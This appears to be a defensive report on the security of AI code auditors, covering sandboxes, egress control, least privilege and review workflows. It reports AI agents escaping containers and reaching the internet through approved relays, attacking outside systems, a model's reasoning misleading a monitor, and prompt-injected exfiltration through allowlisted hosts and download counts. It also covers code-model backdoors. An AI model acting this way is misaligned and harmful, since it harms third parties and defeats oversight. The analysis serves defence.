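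After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often models compromise systems outside their task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt could cut the rate to less than 1% of the baseline, which was a research model with light, generic instructions. One passage of OpenAI's report calls this the Codex harness, which would make the result directly relevant to its code auditors, but another calls it the ChatGPT harness.

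This is the best evidence that ordinary use is safer, though OpenAI doesn't give the baseline rate. If 30% of the research runs had attacked outside systems, for example, a cut to 1% of that would leave 3 runs in 1,000. One small team might never see such an attack, but a service that runs thousands of similar jobs a day would see several. The harness and the instructions both changed in the comparison, so it doesn't show which helped. The instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds, and AISI's replays suggest that this alone could matter a lot.

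OpenAI also has a second model that reviews risky tool calls before they run. In another preliminary experiment, this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face run that OpenAI tested.

#### What audits share with the tests

An audit that confirms flaws by exploiting them is more like a hacking test. Some of its tasks are bound to be impossible, because it is meant to find out which suspected flaws are real, and those that aren't have no honest exploit. In a well-designed audit, "could not reproduce" counts as a finished result, whereas in a hacking test only capturing the flag counts. An auditor told to produce a working exploit for every finding would be under much the same pressure as OpenAI's agents.

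Such an audit also needs a model with real hacking skill, and the audit may run for hours, with the model's context compacted several times. A classifier that blocks exploits can also hinder legitimate testers, which gives security teams a reason to seek access to a model without that classifier.

Anthropic's invited partners used Mythos 5 without Fable 5's classifiers, iTnews reported in August. According to Kumari, Anthropic gave an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to selected technology companies and infrastructure providers in April 2026 to find and fix software flaws. US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 in June. When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic restored access for a limited group of approved US organisations, and the model remained restricted to selected cybersecurity partners. So the customers most likely to use a model for exploit testing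 had access to Mythos 5, which had the worst record in these experiments.

Anthropic's October assessment describes the underlying failures as "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents" (quoted in The Indian Express, *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*). AISI (2026) makes a similar point about long tasks that run without human supervision. Neither has shown that the failures occur in code audits, though, and Järviniemi and colleagues say their experiments provide no evidence about tasks other than hacking challenges.

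An auditor's poor reasoning can also mislead whoever checks its work. Anthropic tried a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run and looks for sabotage or reckless behaviour. The monitor missed Mythos 5's PyPI attack because the model's reasoning misled the monitor into treating the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

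#### Which audits the evidence covers

The evidence applies most directly to testers that work unattended for hours, especially with relaxed filters and instructions to keep going until an exploit works. It also applies to a scanner when it validates its findings, because it is then working as a tester, usually on a copy of the project.

It applies much less to a scanner that only reads code, or to a reviewer that usually finishes a pull request within minutes. Neither is told to attack anything, and neither has much time to drift from its task. The risk is higher for a reviewer that has a shell and instructions to build the project, because a missing dependency can leave it as stuck as OpenAI's agent was with its spreadsheet.

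## Can an auditor that only writes reports and patches do harm?

Yes, because people act on what it writes. An auditor that can't run code, merge changes or publish anything can still propose a bad fix. If a maintainer accepts it, the program's users get it with the next update. The auditor's reports, even the accurate ones, also take up maintainers' time. Until users have installed the fixes, its findings are a list of ways to attack their software.

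### Patches that stop the crash but leave the flaw

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 AI agents could fix 213 security flaws in 32 C and C++ projects. Each task included an input that made the program crash. Earlier tests often accepted any patch that stopped such a crash. *PatchBench* also tried other inputs that trigger the same flaw, ran the project's own tests, and checked that harmless inputs still gave the same output as in a version the researchers had repaired by hand.

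The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 207 tasks (97.2%) but fixed the flaw correctly in only 126 (59.2%), so 81 of the patches that seemed to work (39%) were wrong. On average, the 11 agents stopped the crash in 83.1% of tasks and fixed the flaw correctly in 45.3%. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's share of correct fixes only to 61.5%.

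In 41 of Codex's 81 failures, the agent had added a check near the crash that blocked one path to the flaw and left others open. In an example from an earlier set of tasks, the compiler for mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language, miscounted a function's arguments, and the program crashed later when another component tried to read them. The human developers corrected the count. The agent added a check at the point of the crash, which stopped that crash, but a similar operation could still read the wrong memory. Some programs would also have run without crashing and used the wrong arguments.

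Other patches removed features that users needed. One agent fixed a flaw that crashed nDPI, a library that analyses network traffic, by deleting the whole block of code that extracts details of encrypted connections.

New memory errors were much rarer. On average, agents passed the check for them in 95.7% of tasks, so a bad patch is more likely to leave a flaw that people wrongly believe is fixed or to stop a feature from working properly.

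These failure rates are probably higher than those for security fixes in general, because Shen and colleagues deliberately chose flaws whose cause lies away from the crash. The agents also used models that now have successors. But *SoK* (2026), a study of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, found a similar problem with different tasks. Of 53 patches from Claude Code, 20 passed every automatic check, but human reviewers found that they were wrong.

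The agents in *PatchBench* could compile the program and test their patches, but an auditor that can't run code has to submit its patches untested. *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) tested something closer to that auditor, a Gemini Flash model that wrote patches for vulnerable Java code without running anything. Only 24.8% of its 319 patches were fully correct. Another 10.3% passed all the functional tests but left the program open to attack, and these are the ones that a busy maintainer is most likely to merge. The model was fairly weak and had one prompt per attempt, so a current auditor should do better.

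An auditor can also propose a patch that adds a flaw. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that scans open-source projects, sent 45 reports to curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data over the internet. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, curl's founder, Stenberg (2026), writes that one report had the issue backwards. The maintainers noticed that its suggested change would have replaced correct code and introduced the vulnerability the report warned about.

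### A model trained to miss the flaw

The mistakes described so far are unintentional, but someone could also tamper with the model itself. An outsider can stop an AI reviewer from reporting a flaw by planting text in a pull request, but tampering happens earlier, during training. The attacker adds examples to the training data that pair a trigger, such as an unusual variable name, with a wrong answer. Developers often collect this data from public repositories, so an outsider may be able to contribute some of it. The trained model then has a backdoor, so it works normally until the trigger appears in its input and then gives the attacker's answer. An auditor with a backdoor could report that a flawed function is safe or write a flawed patch.

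In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in small code models by poisoning 0.1% of the training data. On a task where the model decides whether code contains a vulnerability, a renamed identifier produced the attacker's chosen verdict 92.8% of the time. Two triggers made of code that never runs produced it 70.7% and 73.9% of the time. For those two, an untampered model already gave the same verdict on more than half of the inputs, so the backdoor added only 14 and 18 percentage points.

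Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. The backdoored model's performance on normal code stayed within one point of an untampered model's, and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) notes that a tester would have to guess the trigger. Retraining may not remove the backdoor. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes earlier work in which poisoned models kept their backdoors after further training on clean data.

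All of this is laboratory evidence. None of these papers reports that anyone has tampered with a commercial auditor, and the models that Lee and colleagues poisoned are far smaller than those behind commercial auditors.

### What the reports cost maintainers

Through 2025, the curl project received so many AI-written reports of invented flaws that on 1 February 2026 it ended its bug bounty, the scheme that paid people for finding flaws. According to LWN, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, first asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. Banning them didn't work well because they could open new accounts.

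The invented reports then largely disappeared, but the workload grew. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) dates the change to March, when the share of reports describing a real vulnerability recovered to about 15 or 16%. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, *The pressure*, 2026). For several days in October, it received about ten a day (Stenberg, weekly letter, 2026). Every recent report had involved AI to some extent. Reporters rarely name their tools, but many presumably run AI scanners on other people's code.

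The reports from OSS Scanner show how this work fails. The curl project had asked for the scan, and the scanner described all 45 of its findings as vulnerabilities.

| Curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but only five were the kind of problem the scanner had claimed. Somebody still had to read all of them. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) estimates that each issue takes hours to days of work. Even at three hours each, 45 reports would take one person 135 hours, or more than three working weeks. Thirteen days after the email arrived, curl had an initial verdict on every report, but 11 problems still needed fixing.

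This overload can affect curl's users. Since 26 October the project has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more people can help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws before a fix reaches users. He sees no way to avoid this, but limits the risk by keeping more serious flaws private.

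When Stenberg asked other projects in April, maintainers from more than 25, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, confirmed that they were seeing the same trend as curl. Some projects have stopped accepting AI-generated reports, according to *Raportet e sigurisë të krijuara me AI po mbingarkojnë mirëmbajtësit e programeve*, an Albanian account of a CyberScoop story. This saves the maintainers time, but they will also turn away reports of real flaws.

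### A store of unfixed flaws

A report usually has to stay secret for a while. Under the usual convention, which Anthropic follows, the finder publishes a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that happens sooner. Until then, the auditor's operator holds a list of flaws that attackers would want.

The largest such list with public figures comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software, and from the company's own scans of open-source code. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relayed the first count for open-source projects, which Anthropic (2026) has since updated.

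| Date (2026) | Flaws disclosed to maintainers | Projects | Known to be patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 281 | 97 (6%) |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 680 | 629 (12%) |

The share of disclosed flaws with a known patch doubled, but the number without one rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those 164 days, Anthropic disclosed about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic, and others had only just received their reports.

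The full store is larger because it also includes findings that Anthropic hasn't sent to anyone. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counts 37,966 findings in all in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). That total probably includes many candidates that no person has checked. VulnCheck also found 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, so the number of usable flaws is lower.

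The reports to curl came with reproducers, which are files or programs that trigger the flaw, so a thief who stole such a list would not have to find the flaws again. But taking over a machine often requires much more work than triggering a bug, and most of the curl findings were not vulnerabilities. That work is getting easier, though. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* describes laboratory tests in which an unreleased Anthropic model turned flaws it had found into working attacks on five major platforms. Anthropic had reported those flaws before publishing the results, and fixes were available.

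None of these accounts describes a leak of Glasswing's findings. But an ordinary company that runs a scanner has its own smaller store of findings, which may include flaws in open-source packages that thousands of other companies use. Someone who stole the scanner's credentials could read those findings without touching any code.

### Patching in a hurry

Publishing a fix creates a different risk, because attackers can study it to work out the flaw. Google has reported that attackers now use language models for this, so users have less time to install an update before the flaw is exploited.

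In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA). In a report that KSL carried as *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, the Associated Press found a reasonably direct link to AI in the case of the NSA, which lost an internal network for classified communications on 17 November.

The previous month, AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs a large share of the world's websites, and urgent calls to update had followed. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency said only that the network went down during scheduled routine maintenance. Both accounts can be true, since installing patches is routine maintenance.

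The other outages are poor evidence for this route. Microsoft traced its failure partly to a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and denied that AI was the cause. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them.

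Even in the NSA's case, the auditor worked as intended. Leaving the PHP flaws in place might have led to much worse than a day's outage. The harm came from how quickly people had to respond, and that pressure may increase. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic plans to give maintainers only 30 days before it publishes serious flaws. With a shorter period, fewer flaws stay secret for long, but there is less time to test the fixes.

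### What AI auditors have helped to fix

The benefits are large, at least as measured by the number of flaws found. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source code added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total were rated high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the partners' figures come from only 33 organisations and that more than 9,300 patches were out by October. That is about one patch for every 14 flaws, though a single patch can fix several.

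The number of attacks these fixes prevented is harder to estimate. VulnCheck attributes 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. This could mean that the auditors found the flaws before attackers did, or that most of the flaws would never have interested attackers.

Curl is the only project where some of the burden of AI audits can be compared with the benefits. The batch of reports from OSS Scanner took a lot of checking, but only four were of no use at all. Another AI auditor had already done well at curl. Its maker, AISLE, credits it with 24 pull requests and five catalogued vulnerabilities there, and curl now uses the tool. Stenberg says that every fix makes curl better, but that the project may reconsider taking part in Anthropic's programme if the findings stay this trivial.

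OpenAI's programme, Patch the Planet, sends maintainers tested patches and works with them throughout the process. Maintainers have accepted 458 of its 661 patches, or 69%. Anthropic's 12% is the share of disclosed flaws with a known fix, a different measure, so comparing them reveals little about which company finds better flaws. The patches may not be the main reason for OpenAI's rate. Stenberg finds that he can usually fix a flaw quickly once he has confirmed it, and that most of the time goes into assessing the report, so OpenAI's help with checking may save maintainers more work than its patches do.

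## Will a sandbox keep the auditor in?

A sandbox can't stop a bad patch, because people take the patch out themselves. It can limit what a hijacked or overreaching auditor does directly. But in the best-documented failures of 2026, the way out was a service that the sandbox allowed, such as a package server or an approved website.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagines a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The customer can keep the program away from most files, but it has to see some data to do its work. Lampson asks how the customer can prevent it from passing that data to the program's owner. Such a leak usually leaves no sign, unlike a badly done job, which leaves wrong results as evidence.

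A program would be confined if it could keep nothing between runs and could not call any other program. Lampson calls this total isolation and adds that it is "quite impractical". Even opening a file is a call to the operating system, and a program can signal through it. If the system refuses to open a file that is already in use, a second program can find out whether the file is in use by trying to open it. A program can also signal by working the machine harder at some moments than others, because other programs can detect the slowdown.

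A sandbox can't completely isolate an AI code auditor, even in normal use, because the auditor's model usually runs on a provider's machines and the auditor has to deliver a report to somebody.

Lampson's more practical rule lets a confined program call another program, as long as the customer trusts the second program not to leak or confines it too. He sorts the possible leaks into three groups. Some go through storage that an outsider can read later. Others go through legitimate outputs, such as the bill for the program's services, which the program's owner also sees. An auditor's review comment belongs in this second group. The rest are covert channels, which nobody designed for communication, such as the slowdown. Where closing a channel is impractical, Lampson suggests limiting how much information it can carry.

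### Separating the auditor from its machine

#### Process restrictions

The lightest layer is a set of rules that the operating system applies to a running program. Coding agents commonly use Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The rules typically let a command write only inside the project folder and deny it direct network access.

These rules apply to what the command actually does. This is an advantage over a harness that checks only the command's text, because the shell may interpret that text differently than the harness does. *ParseGap* (2026) examined eight coding agents and found that all of them pass the approved text to a system shell.

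Process restrictions barely slow an audit, but they stop some tools from working. According to Anthropic's sandboxing guide for Claude Code, Docker doesn't run inside the sandbox and most database drivers can't connect. An auditor that needs Docker or a database connection has to run those commands outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. If such a command takes instructions from a project file, the auditor can edit that file first and so choose what runs outside the sandbox.

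The restricted program still shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine, so a kernel flaw may let it escape. The harness is another weak point because it decides which commands to exempt from the sandbox. CodeRabbit's server was compromised because one tool ran without a sandbox.

#### Containers

A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network. The operator can supply a read-only copy of the code and nothing else. A container slows the program only a little but takes more work to set up, and an audit that builds the project also needs somewhere to write files.

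Containers share the host's kernel too. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to get out of a container belonging to the package server Artifactory. They gained full control of the host and moved on to connected systems. An operator can also undo the isolation by accident. If an audit has to build containers, the operator may give the auditor access to Docker's control socket, which in effect gives it control of the host. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview saturates the paper's public benchmark of container escapes.

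A product called gVisor reduces the dependence on the host's kernel by handling most of a program's requests itself. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* says that gVisor barely slows pure computation, but that work that opens and closes many files can run 10 to 200 times slower. This slowdown may affect a scanner reading a large repository.

#### Virtual machines

A virtual machine runs its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the host. A flaw in that kernel therefore doesn't directly expose the host, although one in the hypervisor or the simulated hardware might. Firecracker, which is designed to start small virtual machines quickly, starts one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. Anthropic still rates the performance overhead of virtual machines as high.

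Sandboxes also make the auditor harder to watch. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine. Companies found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not live monitoring.

### Controlling what leaves

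AISI gave its agents an internet connection, and they used it to attack outsiders. They never tried to break out of their virtual machines. Isolating an auditor from the machine it runs on mainly protects the operator. Protecting third parties depends more on controlling egress, the network traffic that leaves the environment.

The simplest control is to block all network access. A reviewer that only reads code loses little, but one that builds the project often has to download its dependencies first. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's cloud service first runs setup scripts with network access to install the dependencies. It then removes any configured secrets and, by default, disconnects the network before the model starts work. This protects well against a hijacked model, but a malicious dependency that runs code during installation could still have access to the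 network and the secrets.

An operator can instead permit only a list of hosts (an allowlist) and enforce it with a proxy, a program that all traffic has to pass through. The test environment in *Permission Denied* (2026) does this for coding agents, with a firewall rule that rejects any traffic that bypasses the proxy. Its allowlist has 205 domains, which gives some idea of how many outside sites ordinary development work depends on.

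A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can read little more than the hostname a program requests. On some large hosting networks that carry many sites, a program may be able to name an approved site while reaching another. A decrypting proxy can check for this, but it is another trusted component that the operator has to install and protect.

The proxy that restricts a sandbox's network traffic can also fail. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (May 2026) reported a flaw in Claude Code's own proxy that could let traffic reach unapproved hosts.

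#### What current products do by default

A team that builds its auditor on a general coding agent starts with that agent's defaults, which differ a lot from one agent to another. The table draws on the guides already mentioned, OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, Anthropic's comparison of sandbox environments, and GitHub's firewall documentation.

| Product | Isolation | Network | What stays open |
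|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on a developer's machine | Process restrictions; writes limited to the workspace | Off for commands | Web search through an index kept by OpenAI |
| Codex cloud | Container run by OpenAI | On during setup, then off | Setup scripts have full internet access |
| Claude Code on a developer's machine | None until the user turns the sandbox on | No system-level limit; permission rules apply | Even with the sandbox on, file tools and web fetches run outside it |
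| Claude Code cloud session | Virtual machine run by Anthropic | Allowlist enforced by a proxy | Whatever the allowed sites accept |
| Copilot code review | GitHub's pipeline environment, with a firewall | GitHub's hosts plus common package and container registries | The firewall doesn't cover setup steps or separate tool servers |

Other agents vary just as much. *ParseGap* found that Roo Code has no built-in operating-system sandbox. Gemini CLI supports several kinds of sandbox and removes anything that looks like a credential from a command's environment, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026).

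Claude Code's local defaults need the most attention in a build pipeline. If its sandbox can't start, perhaps because a package is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. Claude Code can also retry a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside, subject to the permission rules. Users can turn off both behaviours in the settings. Most automatic reviewers run unattended, and Anthropic says that even with these settings, the shell sandbox alone isn't sufficient for fully unattended runs. It recommends putting the whole process in a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox program.

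OpenAI says that it doesn't give Codex open-ended outbound access in its own work and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. A pipeline usually has nobody to approve requests, so an auditor there should fail when it asks for a new host.

### When an approved route leads out

OpenAI used Artifactory so that its agents could install software without direct internet access. On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. The agent then got Artifactory to make the requests for it.

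In Lampson's terms, a confined program had called a program that was neither confined nor trustworthy. After the rebuild on 6 July, the server blocked three early attempts to reach outside addresses, but another succeeded about 35 hours later. The agents also built their new message board from folder names. A server that stores anything for one agent and shows it to another is a storage channel, even if it never connects to the internet.

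Some OpenAI workloads also had access to a web cache, which let agents read internet content under central controls. On 26 May, agents used it to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face, which hosts applications for its users. The relay let them reach other sites through Hugging Face, and they used it to send a Google search.

#### A secret in the download count

OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a leak that needs no upload. Anthropic had pre-approved all of Hugging Face's website, including files that anyone could publish there, for Claude Code's web-fetching tool. This approval bypassed the permission prompt and the operator's list of allowed tools, so a reviewer could still fetch pages from Hugging Face when maintainers thought they had restricted its tools.

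Hugging Face counts how often people download a file. An attacker who could get text in front of the model, for example through a pull request, could get it to download particular files and use the counts to recover a secret. The flaw was trusting the site by name, regardless of who controlled the files on it. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.163. The entry, published on 23 June, rates the flaw as medium severity and reports no actual theft.

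Codex cloud can be set to allow only the types of web request that normally read data. That would stop many uploads, but it probably wouldn't close a channel like this one, because downloading a file also counts as reading data.

Limiting the number of requests protects large secrets better than small ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each download can signal one of 256 values, which is 8 bits of information, and that each run is limited to 10 downloads, or 80 bits. An attacker could then steal a 256-bit key in four runs, perhaps four pull requests. Stealing a 10-megabyte codebase the same way would take a million runs. The limit hardly protects the key, which is a good reason to keep keys out of the sandbox.

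#### The attacker's own account

Claude Cowork had a more direct leak. Its allowlist included Anthropic's model service, because the product doesn't work without it. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's workspace could carry hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to that account. The proxy allowed the uploads because they went to an approved destination.

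Anthropic had thought of Cowork's allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as permission to use every function at that domain. It fixed the problem with a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts requests to the service only if they carry that machine's own session token. Cowork isn't a code auditor, but nearly every auditor has to reach a model provider, so the same mistake is easy to make.

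### Checking an allowlist of five hosts

A team's auditor might build and test a project in a sandbox that allows connections to five hosts. The team would ask the same questions about each host. Can the auditor upload anything to it? Can it fetch other addresses for the auditor? Do several jobs share one credential for it?

| Host | Accepts uploads? | Fetches other addresses? | Shared credential? |
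|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Yes, to any account whose key the request carries | Possibly, if it offers web tools | Yes, one key for all jobs |
| Code host | Yes, as comments or files | Yes, if the token can start a pipeline job | No, each job has its own token |
| Public package registry | Yes, from anyone with an account | No | No, downloads need none |
| Internal package server | Yes, the jobs' credential can write | Yes, when a package is missing | Yes, the same one for every job |
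| The team's own list of known flaws, served as plain files | No | No | No |

Only the last host gets a "no" on all three questions. The internal package server is the worst, although it may look safest because the team runs it. OpenAI's server had all three properties. The public registry looks better, but if it publishes download counts, it may have the same weakness as Hugging Face.

The team can remove most of these hosts and still run the audit. It can run the harness outside the sandbox and send only commands inside, so that the sandbox never contacts the model provider. Anthropic also moved Cowork's agent loop outside its virtual machine, mainly for reliability, and says the security impact was minimal. An auditor's harness should have no web tools of its own in this setup, because the model could use them to bypass the sandbox.

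A separate job can download the code beforehand, and another can post the finished review. The team can also load the necessary packages onto a server, make it read-only and disconnect it from the internet. The auditor then needs access to only two hosts, the package server and the one with the list of flaws.

The drawback is that some builds will fail because nobody loaded the right package. The auditor's instructions should let it report a failed build as a finished result.

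### What OpenAI and AISI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI moved all work in the affected research environment into small virtual machines and at first blocked all outbound access from them. OpenAI also cut off Artifactory and later removed it from that environment.

The longer plan in OpenAI's technical report assumes that an attacker may take over a workload, a service or a whole machine. High-risk work must run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls around the sandbox and an independent set around the wider cluster. This work is allowed no direct or indirect internet access, and OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that the work can still reach. Other controls should prevent a workload from changing its own network limits. OpenAI is also building tools that use its own models to attack these defences regularly, because a safe configuration can become unsafe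 after a few unrelated changes.

OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring. A model now reads agents' reasoning and actions and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. In June, responders let the test continue. OpenAI says the new monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is an easier claim to make after studying the incident.

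Some of this work was unfinished when OpenAI published the report. The plan also keeps a cached internet service for workflows that need one. Some lower-risk work can use it to fetch live pages, with case-by-case approval. Given what agents did with the earlier web cache in May, this service probably deserves as much suspicion as Artifactory did.

AISI's problem was simpler because it had run its agents, to Willison's surprise, "without any form of network sandboxing at all". He found it entirely unsurprising that they attacked real targets with their safety filters off. AISI partly explains its setup by saying that it wanted to measure what a capable human attacker with internet access could do. It also admits that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough.

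Willison's criticism is fair where third parties are concerned. The agents could have downloaded the tools they needed over a much narrower connection. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and is now building them into its hacking exercises. Staff will have to justify internet access each time. AISI is also adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, and monitoring that can block an action during a run.

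### Which layers still work when one fails?

Egress control remains useful after an agent takes over everything inside the sandbox, provided the control runs outside it. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the agent that had full control of its virtual machine, and the agent got out only through a separate weakness in Artifactory. In Cowork's original design, two of the six main isolation mechanisms worked outside the virtual machine's kernel and would have survived its takeover. But the proxy that fixed Cowork's upload problem runs inside the virtual machine, so a program with full control there might be able to bypass it.

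Isolation also helps when egress control fails, but not as much. The Cowork attack could upload files from the user's workspace, but the virtual machine hid the rest of the computer. If the sandbox contains only public code and no credentials, leaking its contents does little harm. But an open connection still lets an auditor attack outsiders, even if the sandbox hides all of the operator's files.

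Process restrictions are a weaker backup for a container than a virtual machine, because the same kernel enforces both the restrictions and the container. They can still block an ordinary mistake or an attack that doesn't exploit a kernel flaw. Running the container inside a virtual machine adds a boundary that doesn't depend on the kernel the container uses.

Shared components matter more than the number of layers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of two layers fails in 5% of serious attacks. If the failures are independent, both layers fail in 0.25% of attacks. If both also rely on one component that an attacker defeats in 2% of attacks, and they otherwise fail as before, both fail in about 2.2% of attacks (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025), roughly nine times as often. A third layer that relies on the same component could not bring the rate below 2%.

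OpenAI concludes that controls must be independent, and Anthropic reports that its hypervisor, gVisor and kernel filter have been dependable while the proxy it wrote itself failed. These are individual cases, and neither company gives a rate at which two layers fail together, so nobody can work out the real figures from the public accounts. Anthropic's experience does suggest checking custom components for weaknesses first, since they haven't faced many years of skilled attacks as the older components have.

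An operator can at least test its own setup. Before an agent starts, the environment in *Permission Denied* checks that each forbidden operation and several common workarounds fail, and that permitted operations still work. The same checks would have caught a sandbox that hadn't started or a connection left open by mistake, but not the unknown flaws in Artifactory.

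## What is the least access an audit needs?

A reviewer or scanner needs to read code and deliver a report. While its model is working, it needs no credentials, no open network connection and no way to change anything outside its own machine. A tester needs far more access, but usually only to a copy of the target that nobody depends on.

### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, states the rule behind these limits, which is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The rule mainly limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also shortens an investigation, because if only one job can publish releases, a team that discovers a bad release has only one job to examine.

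*Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reprints the page for a computer security course, and two of its other rules apply here. Under fail-safe defaults, a program starts with no access and its owner lists what it may do. If the owner leaves out something the program needs, legitimate work is blocked and somebody notices, whereas an omission from a list of forbidden actions lets something through, and normal use may never reveal it. Separation of privilege requires two keys for an important action, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, so deceiving one key holder isn't enough.

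### The minimum for each kind of auditor

The table applies these rules to the model and its tools during the analysis. Separate jobs fetch the code beforehand and deliver the report afterwards.

| | Reviewer | Scanner | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Read-only copy of the accepted code, plus the proposed change | Read-only copy of one repository and its history | Writable, disposable copy of the source and the running program |
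| Tools | Search and view files | Search, view files, and run analysis tools with the owner's settings | A shell, build tools and attack tools, all inside the copy |
| Network | None | None | The copy, stand-ins for outside services, and a read-only package server |
| Credentials | None | None | Test accounts that exist only on the copy |
| Right to publish | None; another job posts one comment | None; another job files a private report | None; another job files a private report with any suggested patch |

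All three still need a model, which the harness can reach from outside the sandbox or through a proxy that holds the key.

The credentials row differs most from common practice. To audit eight repositories, for example, a team can run a fresh copy of the scanner on each one in turn, with access to only that repository. Malicious text in one repository then can't lead the scanner to the other seven.

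### Building a least-privilege review

If a public project on GitHub wants an automatic review of every pull request, including those from strangers, it can split the work into three jobs. One fetches the code, one runs the model, and one posts the result.

#### Take instructions from accepted code

GitHub has two main triggers for such a workflow. The ordinary trigger uses the workflow file from the pull request, which a stranger may have edited, so GitHub gives the job a read-only token and no other secrets. The privileged trigger, `pull_request_target`, uses the workflow file from the project's main branch and can give the job secrets. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that this is safe only if the job runs nothing from the pull request.

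GitHub has tightened the privileged trigger several times. According to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), since December 2025 the workflow file has always come from the main branch, even when the pull request targets an older branch with an outdated workflow. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released a version of its code-fetching component that by default blocks attempts to fetch a stranger's pull request into a privileged job. GitHub also introduced a policy that blocks the trigger in public repositories whose owners haven't set their own policy, and scheduled its enforcement on existing repositories for 2 December 2026.

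These defaults leave gaps. The new component doesn't block workflows that start from a comment on an issue or that fetch the code by another method. Owners can also opt out, and a project that wants AI reviews of strangers' work has a reason to. GitHub tells owners who do to inspect the stranger's code only as data and never run it. An AI reviewer also has to treat guidance files such as CLAUDE.md as data, rather than follow them as instructions.

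An audit is safer when the folder where the harness looks for instructions holds the accepted code, and the proposed change is supplied as a plain text file of changed lines. Supplying the change as a second copy of the whole project is riskier, because some harnesses also search subfolders for instructions.

Anthropic has moved partly in this direction. OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* describes a flaw in Claude Code Action, which loaded a list of tool servers from the pull request and enabled them all. An outsider could use this to run code on the runner and steal the workflow's secrets. Version 1.0.74 fixes the flaw by restoring the list and the `.claude` settings folder from the pull request's target branch. OSV's description of the fix doesn't mention CLAUDE.md.

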